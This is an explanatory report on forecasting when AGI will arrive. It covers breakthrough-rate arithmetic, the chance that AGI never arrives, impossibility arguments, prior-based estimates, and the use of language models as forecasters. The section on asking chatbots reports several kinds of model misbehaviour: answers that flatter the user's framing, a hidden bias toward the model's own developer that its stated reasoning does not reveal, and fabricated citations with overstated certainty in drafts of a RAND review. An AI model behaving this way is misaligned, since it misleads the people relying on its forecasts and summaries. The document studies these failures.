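### Why Erdil still says 2040

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, has a median date of 2040 for full automation. He told Patel that he mainly disagrees with Kokotajlo about the "software-only singularity", in which AI learns to use a fixed stock of chips and a roughly fixed amount of data so much more efficiently that ten years of progress might take six months. Erdil gives this a 10–20% chance of happening in the next three years, while Kokotajlo gives it more than 50%.

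Erdil thinks the evidence is too thin to be confident that the feedback loop would continue through many tenfold improvements, though he doesn't claim to know that it will fail. If it stops early, further progress has to wait for more chips and real-world data, which take years to accumulate. The TasteVal results fit this view reasonably well, since they show fast gains in efficiency but not yet in the quality of research output.

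When Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu appeared on the podcast in April 2025, Patel titled the opening part of their conversation "AGI will take another 3 decades", which pointed to about 2055. If that referred to roughly the same event, Erdil's date moved 15 years earlier, to 2040, in 19 months. Someone with a median of 2040 can still take the next few years seriously. Erdil and Kokotajlo agreed that a 20% chance and a 50% chance both call for a plan.

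Some of Erdil's predictions can soon be used to check whether some of the gaps are closing. He expects that by next year AI will be able to beat any video game on Steam, the largest online games shop, and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed. If he is right, the objections about learning unfamiliar tasks and about physical skill will both look much weaker by the end of 2027. He evidently thinks full automation would still be far off, because workers do many things that are harder to learn than playing a game or folding laundry.

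### Was reasoning training a breakthrough?

People on both sides can cite reasoning models as evidence. OpenAI introduced the first of these models in 2024, using methods that were already known. Reinforcement learning dates from the 1980s, and by 2022 researchers knew that models solve more problems when they write out intermediate steps. OpenAI's achievement was to combine the two at large scale on problems with checkable answers. In Jaffe and Sherburn's categories, that would probably count as combining or modifying known components.

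The transformer might not count as a breakthrough either. Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher and a friend of Patel, thinks researchers could have built it two years earlier, because many of them already recognised the value of attention, its central mechanism. If only entirely new ideas count as breakthroughs, the field went from models that could barely write a paragraph to GPT-6 with hardly any, which makes it easier to believe that AGI needs none.

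If a breakthrough is any new method that changes how much models improve with more computing power, reasoning training was clearly one, since it seems to have caused the acceleration that Epoch AI found. By that definition, someone who said in 2023 that language models needed a new method, not just larger pretraining runs, was right. But that person might also have expected the new method to take 20 years instead of the one year it took.

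Much of the disagreement about whether AGI needs a breakthrough is therefore about what counts as a breakthrough. Two forecasters can avoid this dispute by naming the ability they think is missing and a test for it, such as learning a new office job from a month of ordinary feedback. Each can then estimate the probability that AI will pass the test by a certain date.

### How quickly breakthroughs arrive

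Suppose the critics are right and AGI needs two more breakthroughs. That alone doesn't make AGI distant. If breakthroughs arrive at random at an average rate of r a year, the chance of getting at least two within t years is

P = 1 − e^(−rt) × (1 + rt)

The expression after the minus sign is the chance of getting no breakthroughs or only one. At a rate of 0.5 breakthroughs a year, rt is 2.5 after five years, and the chance of getting both is 71%. At 0.1 a year, the chance over the same period is 9%.

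| Average rate | Chance of one within five years | Chance of two | Chance of three | Median wait for two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 a year | 92% | 71% | 46% | 3.4 years |
| 0.2 a year | 63% | 26% | 8% | 8.4 years |
| 0.1 a year | 39% | 9% | 1% | 16.8 years |

Starting from December 2026, the median date for having both can fall anywhere from spring 2030 to autumn 2043, so two people who agree completely about what language models lack could still give median dates more than 13 years apart.

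The historical rate of major breakthroughs is uncertain because it depends on which advances count. Counting only the transformer in 2017 and reasoning training in 2024 gives two in nine and a half years, or about 0.2 a year. Adding large-scale pretraining and training on human feedback gives about 0.4 a year, which raises the chance of two more within five years from 26% to 59%. The historical rate also comes from a period when people did nearly all the research. If AI doubles a rate of 0.1 a year, the chance of two within five years rises from 9% to 26%. It would rise less if the missing methods work only in very large experiments, since such experiments depend more on chips than on researchers.

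The calculation leaves out the time between finding a method and building something with it. ChatGPT came five years after the transformer. If AGI takes two years of engineering after the second breakthrough, both breakthroughs have to come within three years for AGI to arrive within five. That lowers the chance from 71% to 44% at the faster rate, and from 9% to 4% at the slower rate.

A forecaster who can't choose between rates of 0.5 and 0.1 breakthroughs a year can give each a 50% chance, and the probability of both breakthroughs within five years is then 40%. If three years passed with no breakthrough, the chance that the faster rate is correct would fall to 23%, because that outcome is more than three times as likely at the slower rate. The probability of getting both in the following five years would also be about 23%.

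## Allowing for AGI arriving much later or never

If AGI needs two more breakthroughs, and such breakthroughs come on average once a decade, AGI will probably take more than ten years to arrive. Under these assumptions it always arrives eventually, so a forecast should also allow for the possibility that it never does.

People who say "never" can mean different things. Some think no machine could match human thought. Others think language models can't, but another kind of system might. Some expect a war, a ban or a lack of money to end the work before it succeeds. Others think AI will keep improving without ever reaching a point that deserves to be called AGI.

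### How a chance of never changes a forecast

Let q be the probability that AGI never arrives, and G(t) the chance that it arrives by time t if it arrives at all. Then

P(AGI by t) = (1 − q) × G(t)

This probability reaches 50% when G(t) equals 0.5 / (1 − q), so a median date exists only if q is below one half. For the table below, suppose that if AGI arrives at all, it has the same chance of arriving each year and a 50% chance of arriving within ten years.

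| Probability of never | Median wait | Chance within 10 years | Chance within 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 years | 50% | 97% |
| 10% | 12 years | 45% | 87% |
| 20% | 14 years | 40% | 78% |
| 40% | 26 years | 30% | 58% |
| 50% | None | 25% | 48% |

A 10% chance that AGI never arrives hardly matters to someone planning for the next decade, but it matters much more for claims about the distant future, such as "AGI is almost certain by 2100". Experts on the LEAP panel gave AGI an 80% chance of arriving before 2100, and the remaining 20% covers both "after 2100" and "never".

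The probability of never should rise as time passes without AGI. If AGI has not arrived by time t, it becomes

q / (q + (1 − q) × (1 − G(t)))

Suppose a forecaster gives a 10% chance that AGI never arrives (q) and an 80% chance that, if it does arrive, it arrives within ten years (G). Out of 1,000 imaginary futures, AGI arrives within ten years in 720, later in 180, and never in 100. If ten years pass without AGI, only the last 280 futures are still possible, so the probability that it never arrives rises to 100 in 280, or 36%. With G at 95%, that probability would rise to 69%, and with G at 30%, it would rise only to 14%.

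However, a forecaster who misses a date should also suspect that the date was too early. Suppose someone gives a 45% chance to a fast case, where AGI has an 80% chance of arriving within ten years, a 45% chance to a slow case, where it has a 20% chance, and a 10% chance to AGI never arriving. After ten years without AGI, the probability that it will never arrive rises only from 10% to 18%, while the probability of the slow case rises from 45% to 65%.

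### Arguments that no machine could do it

The best-known mathematical argument against AGI starts from a theorem that the logician Kurt Gödel proved in 1931. He showed how to write, for any consistent set of formal rules that can express basic arithmetic, a statement that amounts to "these rules cannot prove this statement". The statement is true, but the rules can't prove it. In 1961 the philosopher J. R. Lucas argued that a person can see that the statement is true, so no machine that follows fixed rules can match a human mind. The physicist Roger Penrose developed the argument in two books, and *Mind, Mechanism, and Materialism* (2025) still cites both men in its case against AGI.

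But to see that the statement is true, a person must know that the rules are consistent, meaning that they never lead to a contradiction, and nobody could check that for rules as complicated as a mind's. Gödel's theorem also applies only to consistent rules. Alan Turing pointed out in 1947 that such theorems don't limit the intelligence of a machine that is allowed to make mistakes, as both people and language models do. Even if Lucas were right, very few jobs involve Gödel's statements, so a machine could still meet most definitions of AGI.

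Penrose allows that thinking may be a kind of computation, but one that no ordinary computer can carry out, as Michael Guerzhoy of the University of Toronto explains in a survey of sceptical arguments, *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (2026). Penrose does not claim that thought is beyond physics, so if he is right, engineers might still one day build a machine that uses the same physics as the brain.

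In his 1972 book *What Computers Can't Do*, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued that skill depends on practical know-how and a sense of what matters, which nobody can write down as rules. This was a good criticism of the AI of his day, which was largely handwritten rules. Neural networks learn without anyone writing the rules down, so the argument doesn't apply to them directly. Dreyfus later added that a network could generalise as people do only if it had a humanlike body and humanlike needs. Today's models give that view some support because they interpret images poorly and don't learn from the work they do, but their skill at conversation and programming, learned mostly from text, counts against it.

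Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith argued in 2023 that the human mind is a complex system whose behaviour mathematics cannot model accurately enough to reproduce. At most, their argument shows that reproducing the mind is impossible with present mathematics. It also depends on the assumption that a machine must reproduce a mind to do the same work, but a chess program can beat the world champion without being able to predict the champion's moves.

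Evolution produced human-level intelligence, which also gives a general reason to doubt that it is out of reach. Guerzhoy applies this to claims that the problem is too hard for any feasible computation. Someone who believes that, and also believes that people are purely physical, must either think that an almost impossibly unlikely event happened on Earth or accept that P = NP. P = NP would mean that every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve, and most computer scientists doubt it. But evolution had hundreds of millions of years and an enormous number of animals to work with, so its success is not evidence that people can do the same soon or with few resources.

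None of these arguments proves that AGI is impossible, but a forecaster might reasonably assign a probability of a few per cent to one of them being right.

### A proof that machines cannot learn to behave like people

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), van Rooij, Guest and colleagues accept that human thought may be computation, but claim to prove that no machine can feasibly learn it from data.

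They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who has perfect data on how people behave in different situations and can use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet. She has to find a program A, small enough to fit in her computer's memory, that satisfies

Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s| / |B| + ε(n)

Here s is a situation, A(s) is what the program does in it, B_s is the set of things a person might do in it, and B is the set of all possible behaviours. If a person might do any of 10 things out of 1,000 possible behaviours, a random choice would look human 1% of the time. The program has to beat that by only a small margin, ε(n), where n is the length of the description of the situation. The person building the program doesn't have to succeed every time. Van Rooij and colleagues made the task this easy because, if even this is infeasible, building a humanlike AI must be too.

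Their proof uses a puzzle about a data source that produces strings of ones and zeros, each with a one-digit answer. Either some short, fast program predicts every answer, or no short program does noticeably better than tossing a coin. In 2022 the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara proved that telling the two cases apart is intractable, meaning that the work grows so fast with the length of the strings that no computer could finish it for long ones. If Dr Ingenia had a fast way to learn human behaviour, she could run it on the puzzle's data and test the resulting program on fresh examples. Beating a coin toss would show that a perfect predictor exists, and failing to beat it would show that none does. She would have solved an intractable puzzle, so her fast method can't exist. Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that anything like a human mind is "astronomically unlikely" to appear in the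 next few decades.

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, found a gap in the argument. Dr Ingenia needs a method that works on human behaviour, but the proof requires one that works on any data that a computer can generate efficiently, including data scrambled with a cryptographic function to hide its pattern. Computer scientists already knew that no method can learn all such data. Human behaviour has a great deal of structure, and a method could exploit it while failing on scrambled data.

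Guerzhoy shows that if the proof worked, it would also rule out tasks that machines can already learn. With "the correct labels for photographs" in place of "human behaviour", the same steps would prove that no machine can learn to label the photographs in ImageNet, a standard collection on which neural networks have done well since 2012. They would also prove that no machine can learn to tell whether a picture is brighter than average.

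Language models also cast doubt on the conclusion. Van Rooij and colleagues write that real AI systems fail to meet even Dr Ingenia's low standard. But writing is human behaviour, and Chinchilla typically gives the token that a person wrote next a probability of about 14%, out of tens of thousands of possible tokens. A random guess would be right less than 0.01% of the time. These results on text of limited length can't refute a theorem about how difficulty grows, and predicting text is only part of what people do. But the results make it hard to believe that learned systems can barely beat chance.

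Guerzhoy does not claim to have shown that AGI is possible. Someone might still prove that human behaviour in particular is too hard to learn, but that would require an exact mathematical description of human behaviour, which nobody has.

Some critics make a narrower claim about today's technology. Sublime (2025), in *The AI Race*, argues that deep neural networks, which include language models, are poor candidates for AGI. If that is right, AGI will require another kind of system. This lowers G for the coming decades but does not change q, unless one also thinks that nobody will ever find such a system.

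### What could stop the work

Progress could stall because the money runs out. Suppose a laboratory spends $10 billion on computing this year and, as in Kwa's model, needs 2.6 times as much computing power each year. Even if each dollar buys 40% more computing power every year, the laboratory's annual spending would reach almost $5 trillion in ten years, roughly Germany's annual economic output. Investors will pay for that only if revenue grows nearly as fast. Progress could also slow because power stations and chip factories take years to build.

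Growth in computing power therefore has to slow down, perhaps before AGI arrives. Progress would still continue, because chips and algorithms would keep improving, and Kwa's median date of 2032 already allows for the slowdown. Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, similarly argued in September 2026 that data shortages will slow an intelligence explosion but won't prevent one.

Work on AGI could also stop suddenly. In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely*, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) estimated the chance that various events would delay AGI past 2043 if the world were otherwise on course to build it. They gave regulation 30%, war 30%, pandemics 10%, a delay caused by AI itself 10% and a severe depression 5%. Together these imply a 62% chance of at least one such delay. They expect the risks of regulation and war to rise as AGI approaches, because governments would face frightened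 workers and a country whose rival was about to build AGI might attack before it lost its military standing. A Chinese invasion of Taiwan could shut down most of the world's production of AI chips, even if other countries responded only with sanctions.

These events are much more likely to delay AGI than to prevent it. Countries rebuild factories after wars, and depressions end. A deliberate pause, such as the one Christiano wants, might last only until researchers know how to make AI safe. To prevent AGI permanently, a ban would have to hold in every country with enough chips, and it would become harder to enforce as algorithms improved. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, which is close to recent estimates, a training run that needs 100,000 chips today would need about 400 in five years. The ban would therefore have to cover research as well as large training runs.

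A permanent halt is more likely if AGI is far away, because there is more time for one to happen. If AGI has a constant chance r of arriving each year and a permanent halt has a constant chance h, the chance that the halt comes first is about h / (h + r). If the yearly chance of a halt is 0.5%, this is 9% when the yearly chance of AGI is 5%, and 33% when the yearly chance of AGI is 1%. Someone who expects AGI late should therefore usually also assign a higher probability to it never arriving.

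### If there is no line to cross

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to become far more advanced, but they don't think it is useful to wait for AGI. In *AGI is not a milestone*, published in AI Snake Oil in May 2025, they contrast AGI with the atomic bomb. The bomb's builders knew at once that it worked, and it immediately changed world politics. Narayanan and Kapoor expect neither to be true of AGI. They argue that no level of capability has special significance and that new technologies take decades to change an economy.

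They also think every type of definition has a serious flaw. If AGI means outperforming people at most jobs, reaching it depends on what society allows as well as on the system. An AI can't replace a medical researcher, for example, if nobody lets it run large experiments on patients. A definition based on humanlike thinking requires a way to see inside the system, and one based on test scores encourages companies to build systems that pass the tests but may be of little use elsewhere. According to Rediff's *AGI Dream 'Meaningless'* (2026), Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of neural networks, thinks AI's "jagged intelligence", very strong in some areas and weak in others, makes AGI a poor candidate for the next big breakthrough. He worries that AI could become dangerous while it still has obvious weaknesses.

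The dispute over GPT-6 Astra fits this view well, and Narayanan and Kapoor had warned that companies would have strong reasons to declare AGI.

But people can forecast when an AI system will pass a fixed test, even if nothing dramatic happens that day. Similarly, anyone can work out from a birth certificate when someone will turn 18, though people don't change suddenly at that age. Narayanan and Kapoor also don't rule out sudden change. They accept that AI might be able to improve itself without limit, and want early warning systems for it, but they point out that this could happen well before or after AI meets a given definition of AGI.

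Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) say in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that they don't claim AI progress will stop. They mainly argue that AI's benefits and harms come from its use, which people can influence at many stages. Their view is therefore better treated as a reason to expect disputes over whether AGI has arrived than as a reason to assign a high probability to its never arriving. A forecaster whose question has loose criteria could assign a separate probability to "disputed".

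### Estimating from seventy years without AGI

Researchers have been trying to build AGI since the 1950s, and many people take their failure as a sign that it is far off or impossible. Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, worked out how much this failure should count as evidence. He defined AGI as AI that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more money. He ignored all evidence about how good AI had become and asked what someone should believe if they knew only how much effort had gone into AGI and that it had not yet succeeded.

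Laplace's rule of succession is a traditional way to estimate the chance of something that has never happened. If all n attempts so far have failed, it gives the next one a 1 / (n + 2) chance of success. Counting each year from 1956 to 2020 as an attempt makes 64 failures, so the chance of AGI in 2021 is 1 in 66, and the chance by the end of 2036 is about 20%. But the rule would also have given AGI a 50% chance in the first year of research and a 91% chance within the first ten years, which is absurd for such an ambitious project.

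Davidson therefore chose a lower starting chance. If the chance in the first year is 1/N, then after n failures the chance for the next year is

1 / (N + n / v)

The number v, which he usually set at 1, controls how quickly failure lowers the estimate. With N at 300 and 64 failures, the chance for 2021 is 1 in 364. The chance of no AGI in the 16 years to the end of 2036 is

363/364 × 364/365 × … × 378/379 = 363/379 = 95.8%

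which leaves a 4.2% chance of AGI.

The starting chance matters most. Davidson based it on comparisons with other technologies, including 11 ambitious research projects that took a median of 75 years. He considered anything from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 reasonable. He also tried starting with a 20% probability that AGI is impossible and updating it with the formula above.

| Chance in the first year | AGI by 2036 | AGI by 2036, allowing for impossibility | Probability that AGI is impossible, after 64 failures |
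|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.5% | 1.2% | 21% |
| 1 in 300 | 4.2% | 3.2% | 23% |
| 1 in 100 | 8.9% | 6.3% | 29% |
| 1 in 10 | 18% | 5.9% | 67% |

Failing to build AGI for 64 years is strong evidence that it is impossible only for someone who thought in 1956 that it would be easy. Someone who expected it to take centuries would not be surprised, and would barely change their probability that AGI is impossible.

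One reader of *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”*, an illustrated guide to the method, called the method "useless" because research has no clear-cut "first trial". The reader is right that nothing happened in 1956 that could have succeeded or failed like a coin toss. But if Davidson holds the chance of success over the first 20 years fixed, counting trials in months instead of years gives nearly the same answer.

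The growth in research effort matters more. Davidson's estimate of the chance of AGI by 2036 rose to 8% when he counted work by researchers instead of years, and to 15% when he counted growth in computing power. Averaging several versions, with a 10% initial probability that AGI is impossible, he estimated an 8% chance by 2036 (with a plausible range of 1% to 18%) and a 20% chance by 2100. If AGI had not arrived by 2025, the figure for 2036 would fall to 4.6%.

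That number is very low compared with forecasts made in 2026 because the method leaves out everything AI has learned to do, so it is best used as a starting point. At 4.6%, the odds against AGI by 2036 are about 21 to 1. To reach 50%, a forecaster would need evidence about 21 times as likely in a world where AGI arrives by 2036 as in one where it doesn't. AI's recent progress in mathematics and research may well be evidence that strong, but a forecaster who starts from 4.6% has to explain why.

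### Multiplying ten steps

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders reached a much lower probability by examining what AGI would require. Sanders was then a research engineer at OpenAI. They wrote their paper for a contest whose judges mostly gave AGI a 10–45% chance by 2043. Their forecast is for "transformative AGI", which can do nearly all valuable work, including physical work, for less than $25 an hour and is already in large-scale use. They estimated the chance of each of ten steps, assuming that the earlier ones had succeeded, and multiplied the results. The last column below shows the effect of moving every estimate halfway to 100%.

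| Step, by 2043 | Their estimate | Halfway to 100% |
|---|---|---|
| Find the algorithms | 60% | 80% |
| Make AI learn faster than people | 40% | 70% |
| Get running costs below $25 an hour | 16% | 58% |
| Build cheap, good robots | 60% | 80% |
| Produce enough chips and power | 46% | 73% |
| Avoid delay from regulation | 70% | 85% |
| Avoid delay caused by AI | 90% | 95% |
| Avoid delay from war | 70% | 85% |
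| Avoid delay from pandemics | 90% | 95% |
| Avoid delay from depression | 95% | 97.5% |
| **All ten** | **0.4%** | **12%** |

The chance that every step succeeds can change greatly with how closely the steps are connected. If ten steps each have an 80% chance, the chance of all ten is 11% if they are independent, but 80% if a single cause makes them succeed or fail together. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders account for this by estimating each step's probability on the assumption that the earlier steps have succeeded. Multiplying such estimates is correct however closely the steps are connected. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders also acknowledge that any method that multiplies ten probabilities is "almost fated to produce low odds".

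The arithmetic is sound, but the method requires people to imagine unfamiliar worlds ten times. The 60% estimate for robots, for example, assumes that AI already exists that learns faster than people and costs less than $25 an hour, so companies could put millions of artificial engineers to work on robots. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders say they allowed for such effects, and they did assume that factories would be built much faster than today. But if they allowed for too little help at each step, the errors multiply. Moving every estimate halfway to 100% makes the result 30 times as high.

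The lowest estimate, 16% for running costs, depends heavily on how much computation a brain performs. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders put it at 10^20 to 10^21 operations a second, at least 100,000 times Cotra's figure of 10^15. They thought computers were about 100,000 times less cost-efficient than brains and would improve no more than 100-fold in 15 years. With Cotra's figure, most of that gap disappears. AI already costs much less than people for some skilled work, including the research problems in Jaffe and Sherburn's test.

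Some of their other evidence is also dated. They pointed out that after a decade of work, researchers still couldn't get a simulated worm with 302 neurons to crawl or eat, and that it wasn't obvious AI would drive as well and as cheaply as people by 2043. In November 2026 Fortune reported that Waymo's driverless cars were giving more than half a million rides a week. By the company's own analysis, the cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. But Waymo had just paused its freeway rides after several cars drove into a construction closure, the sort of unusual situation Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expected to cause trouble.

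The demanding target also accounts for much of the low result. A forecast of whether AI will be able to do all desk work at any price can omit the steps for cost, robots and mass production. If the other estimates still hold, the chance by 2043 rises from 0.4% to 9%. Using the same method, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders considered transformative AGI rather likely by 2100.

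## Asking a language model when AGI will arrive

People can ask a chatbot when AGI will arrive instead of working through surveys and trend lines. It will answer in seconds, usually in confident, well-organised prose, and may give a probability.

### Where the answer comes from

A language model bases its answer on patterns in its training text. It might give the token "2032" a 30% probability, but that is the chance that the sentence continues with "2032", not the chance that AGI arrives that year. If the model writes "I'd put it at 30%", it produces that number in the same way as the words around it. A reasoning model may weigh arguments before it settles on a number, which can help, but its answer would be just as fluent if the number were badly wrong.

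The training text also stops at a cut-off date, often many months before the user asks. If it ended in January 2026, it stopped just after many forecasters had moved their dates later. The model's answer would not reflect GPT-6 Astra or METR's study of Anthropic unless someone supplied that information or the model could search the web.

Web search makes a model's answer more current, but the answer then depends on which pages the search returns. In Opper's *AI Roundtable Debate*, published by an AI vendor, four of six models chose 5 to 10 years for the arrival of AGI. Sonar Pro, which cited web pages, chose 10 to 20 years and relied heavily on Gary Marcus's predictions. It also cited a revised *AI 2027* median of 2030 as support, even though its own answer described 2030 as four years away.

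Developers also train models to be careful and agreeable. People tend to give higher ratings to answers they agree with, so a user who writes "AGI is obviously decades away, isn't it?" may get a later date than someone who asks neutrally. The choices offered can also change the answer. In Opper's *AI Roundtable Poll*, Claude Opus 4.6 chose "Within 50 years" and called a forecast of AGI within ten years overconfident. In another debate Opper published, the models argued over individual years, and Claude Opus 4.6 backed 2030. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose 2029, partly because the futurist Ray Kurzweil had predicted that year. A user who didn't see its reasoning could easily mistake its answer for independent support for Kurzweil's prediction.

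### Studies that asked for a probability

In *AI Predicts AGI*, Davide, Torre and colleagues (2024) asked 16 models for the chance of AGI by the end of 2030. The answers ranged from 3% to 47.6%, with a median of 12.5%. Davide and colleagues thought this agreed well with the AI Impacts survey, which gave a 10% chance by 2027. But the survey's estimate was for a date three years earlier, and models trained on experts' opinions are likely to repeat them.

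The models also graded one another's forecasts, and their grades mostly agreed. They gave the highest marks to pplx-70b-online, which ranked last of the 16 on a public leaderboard of chatbot quality. The agreement shows that the models applied similar standards, but not that the forecasts they rated highly were accurate.

In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) tested whether an irrelevant detail could change the answer. They showed six models a post by Marcus criticising language models and asked for the probability that language models would lead to AGI by 2035. Some versions of the post tagged an AI company, which should have made no difference because the question was about AGI from any company. They used three wordings and collected 21,000 answers from each model.

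Claude Opus 4.7 gave a probability about 3.2 percentage points higher when the post tagged Anthropic, which made the model, than when it tagged another company. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a probability about 3.9 points lower when the post tagged its maker, Google. The two GPT models showed no consistent preference. The models' reasoning mostly didn't mention any bias, so reading it usually wouldn't have warned a user.

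These shifts are small compared with the disagreement among human forecasters, but they depended on the wording. Gemini's shift was 9.7 points in the casual version of the question and close to zero in the formal one. Neither study checked whether a model's probabilities for several AGI dates were consistent with each other, though researchers have checked this for other subjects.

### How well AI forecasts events that resolve

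AI systems have become very good at forecasting events in the near future, but a fair test has to keep them from finding the answers. If an event has already happened, the model may have read about it in training or may find a later news report when it searches. The technical report on *AIA Forecaster* gave that system a Brier score of 0.108, against 0.111 for superforecasters (lower is better), but the questions had already resolved. *AI Forecasting in 2026*, a review of 11 analyses, notes that 1.65% of the search results may have leaked information about the outcome.

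*ForecastBench* (2024) tests language models only on events whose outcomes nobody knows yet, so the models can't have learned the answers in training. The Forecasting Research Institute runs the benchmark and keeps adding questions. Some come from prediction markets and forecasting sites, and software generates the rest from data on subjects such as share prices and armed conflicts. In the first results, superforecasters beat every model.

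By July 2026, superforecasters no longer clearly outperformed the best AI systems. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. The institute had forecast this progress quite well. *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* predicted that AI would catch up on database questions in June 2026 and on market questions in August. AI matched the superforecasters on database questions in May, and Cassi's system ranked above them on market questions in July.

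The comparison has a serious weakness, because the superforecasters last made predictions for it in 2024. The institute adjusts the scores for question difficulty, but the newest models and the superforecasters have answered none of the same questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects to this "frozen human baseline". Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a commercial interest, but the institute also acknowledges that its adjustment becomes less reliable over time.

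Good Judgment also points out that the systems see the current market price when they answer a market question, and that GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with those prices. A system can therefore score well by copying the crowd. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) compared 527 ForecastBench entrants with the prices they had been given and found that none clearly beat the prices. The superforecasters didn't either, though they and Cassi's system came closest.

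Metaculus runs a tournament with a live human team. From January to April 2026, ten of its best forecasters, called Pros, answered 99 questions that were also open to bots. Metaculus hid the Pros' forecasts so that the bots couldn't copy them. It then compared the Pros' combined forecast with that of the ten bots that had done best on other questions, using the score

100 × ln(bots' probability / Pros' probability)

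where both probabilities are for the outcome that occurred. According to Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results*, the bots averaged −1.25, with a 95% confidence interval from −4.87 to 2.37. A score of −1.25 means that if the bots gave the outcome 60%, the Pros gave it about 61%. In the previous comparison, in the second quarter of 2025, the bots scored −20, which would put the Pros at 73%. Individually, though, nine of the ten Pros still beat every bot.

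The best bots were also much more complex than a chatbot answering one question. Cassi's system breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and combines forecasts from several models. Metaculus entered simpler bots that searched the news and ran one fixed prompt five times, and the best of those came 18th out of 173.

#### From next month's events to AGI

Typical Metaculus questions were how many cars Tesla would deliver in a quarter and whether OpenAI would file for a stock-market listing by mid-March. The *AIA Forecaster* report notes that Metaculus has also asked its bots about podcast rankings, and that ForecastBench includes questions about chess players' ratings. A forecaster can do well on many of these by finding the latest figures and assuming little will change. In the spring tournament, 67% of the yes-or-no questions resolved "no", and Metaculus prompted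 its own bots to put extra weight on the status quo.

To forecast AGI, a model has to judge whether the status quo will end, perhaps over decades. It can't look up how often similar events have happened, and it has no record of resolved AGI questions to learn from. It can copy the Metaculus forecast, but the user could read that directly. Sarma and colleagues treat it as an open question whether AI systems' calibration on ordinary questions extends to AGI. The tournament results support using a model to help forecast nearer milestones, such as next spring's benchmark scores, but they are only weak evidence that its date for AGI is reliable.

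### Whether the answers fit together

Some errors in a forecast can be found before the outcome is known. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, give the example of a model that assigns each of two parties a 60% chance of winning the same election. Someone could bet against both at those odds and make a profit whoever won. Economists and philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book.

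*Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) looked for guaranteed profits of this kind in 15 models' forecasts of share prices. Each question was asked in a separate session, as different users would ask it. In one case, a model gave a 40.00% chance that a share would fall by no more than a certain amount, and a 38.33% chance that it would stay level or rise by less than that amount. These add up to 78.33%, but when asked for the chance of either outcome, the model answered 81.67%.

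The guaranteed profit ranged from 0.2 cents per dollar staked for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B to 20 cents for Mistral Small 3.2. More coherent models also tended to be more accurate. Even GPT-OSS-120B was less coherent on more distant questions. The profit rose to between 0.7 and 0.8 cents when Andrews and Sarkar asked it about a single day's trading two, five or ten years ahead.

They also tested GPT-OSS-120B, whose answers became less coherent when the user mentioned having had coffee that morning, and much less coherent when the user offered a gut feeling of "around 70%". Adding a relevant news headline also reduced coherence. Repeating the same question hardly helped, because 95% of the answers were identical all five times. Asking all 14 linked questions in one message removed almost all of the incoherence.

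*LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025), however, concluded that most models already handled logical relationships and changes of wording reliably. Andrews and Sarkar set a harder test by looking for any contradiction across the whole set of answers. But they ran their prompt experiments on only one model and one subject, so nobody knows how large these effects would be for AGI dates.

### What RAND had to correct

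Models can also mislead people about the evidence. GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 wrote most of the text of the RAND review of AGI forecasting by Sarma and colleagues, working from the researchers' outlines. The researchers report that they repeatedly had to correct wrong publication years, misattributed quotations and citations of papers that didn't exist. The models also included outdated information, confused separate concepts and made sources sound more certain than they were.

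Correcting the drafts took dozens of rounds, and every co-author then independently checked every reference. Some mistakes of the same kinds remained, including the mismatched definition of HLMI and Armstrong and Sotala's mistaken finding about expert predictions. A person may have introduced these errors, but someone who asks a chatbot to summarise AGI forecasts is unlikely to check the answer nearly as carefully as RAND did.

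Overstated confidence is especially harmful in a forecast. If a model reports "a 50% chance by 2047, if science continues without major disruption" as "experts expect AGI by 2047", the source and the year are still correct, but dropping the probability and the condition has turned the forecast into a confident prediction.

### A better way to ask

A language model can still be a useful assistant for someone making a forecast. This procedure avoids the worst problems:

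1. Give the model today's date and recent sources that disagree, such as the AI Futures Project's November update, the latest LEAP results and Erdil's case for 2040. Open any other source it cites.
2. Define the event with written criteria, and say whether a system that exists only inside a company counts.
3. Ask for the probability that the event will have happened by the end of 2028, 2030, 2035, 2050 and 2100, and the probability that it never happens. Ask for all of these in one message.
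4. Leave out your own guess, your mood and any company's name that the question doesn't need.
5. Start new conversations and ask again in different words that mean the same thing, including the reverse question, "What is the chance that this will not have happened by the end of 2035?" Try models from more than one company.
6. Check that the answers fit together.
7. Ask what evidence would change the probabilities, and by how much.

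If the answers for 2035 range from 40% to 60% across wordings, reporting "52%" would be falsely precise. The true uncertainty is probably wider than that range, because models from different companies learn from much of the same text and can repeat the same mistakes.

#### Spotting an incoherent set

Suppose a user asks these questions in separate conversations, with the same definition of AGI each time. The answers are invented.

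| Question | Answer | What the other answers require |
|---|---|---|
| AGI by the end of 2030? | 35% | At least 42% |
| AGI by the end of 2035? | 60% | – |
| AGI between the start of 2031 and the end of 2035? | 40% | 25% |
| No AGI by the end of 2035? | 45% | 40% |
| AGI by the end of 2050? | 90% | – |
| AGI never? | 15% | At most 10% |
| Median date? | 2038 | Between 2031 and 2035 |
| A superhuman AI researcher by the end of 2028? | 60% | – |
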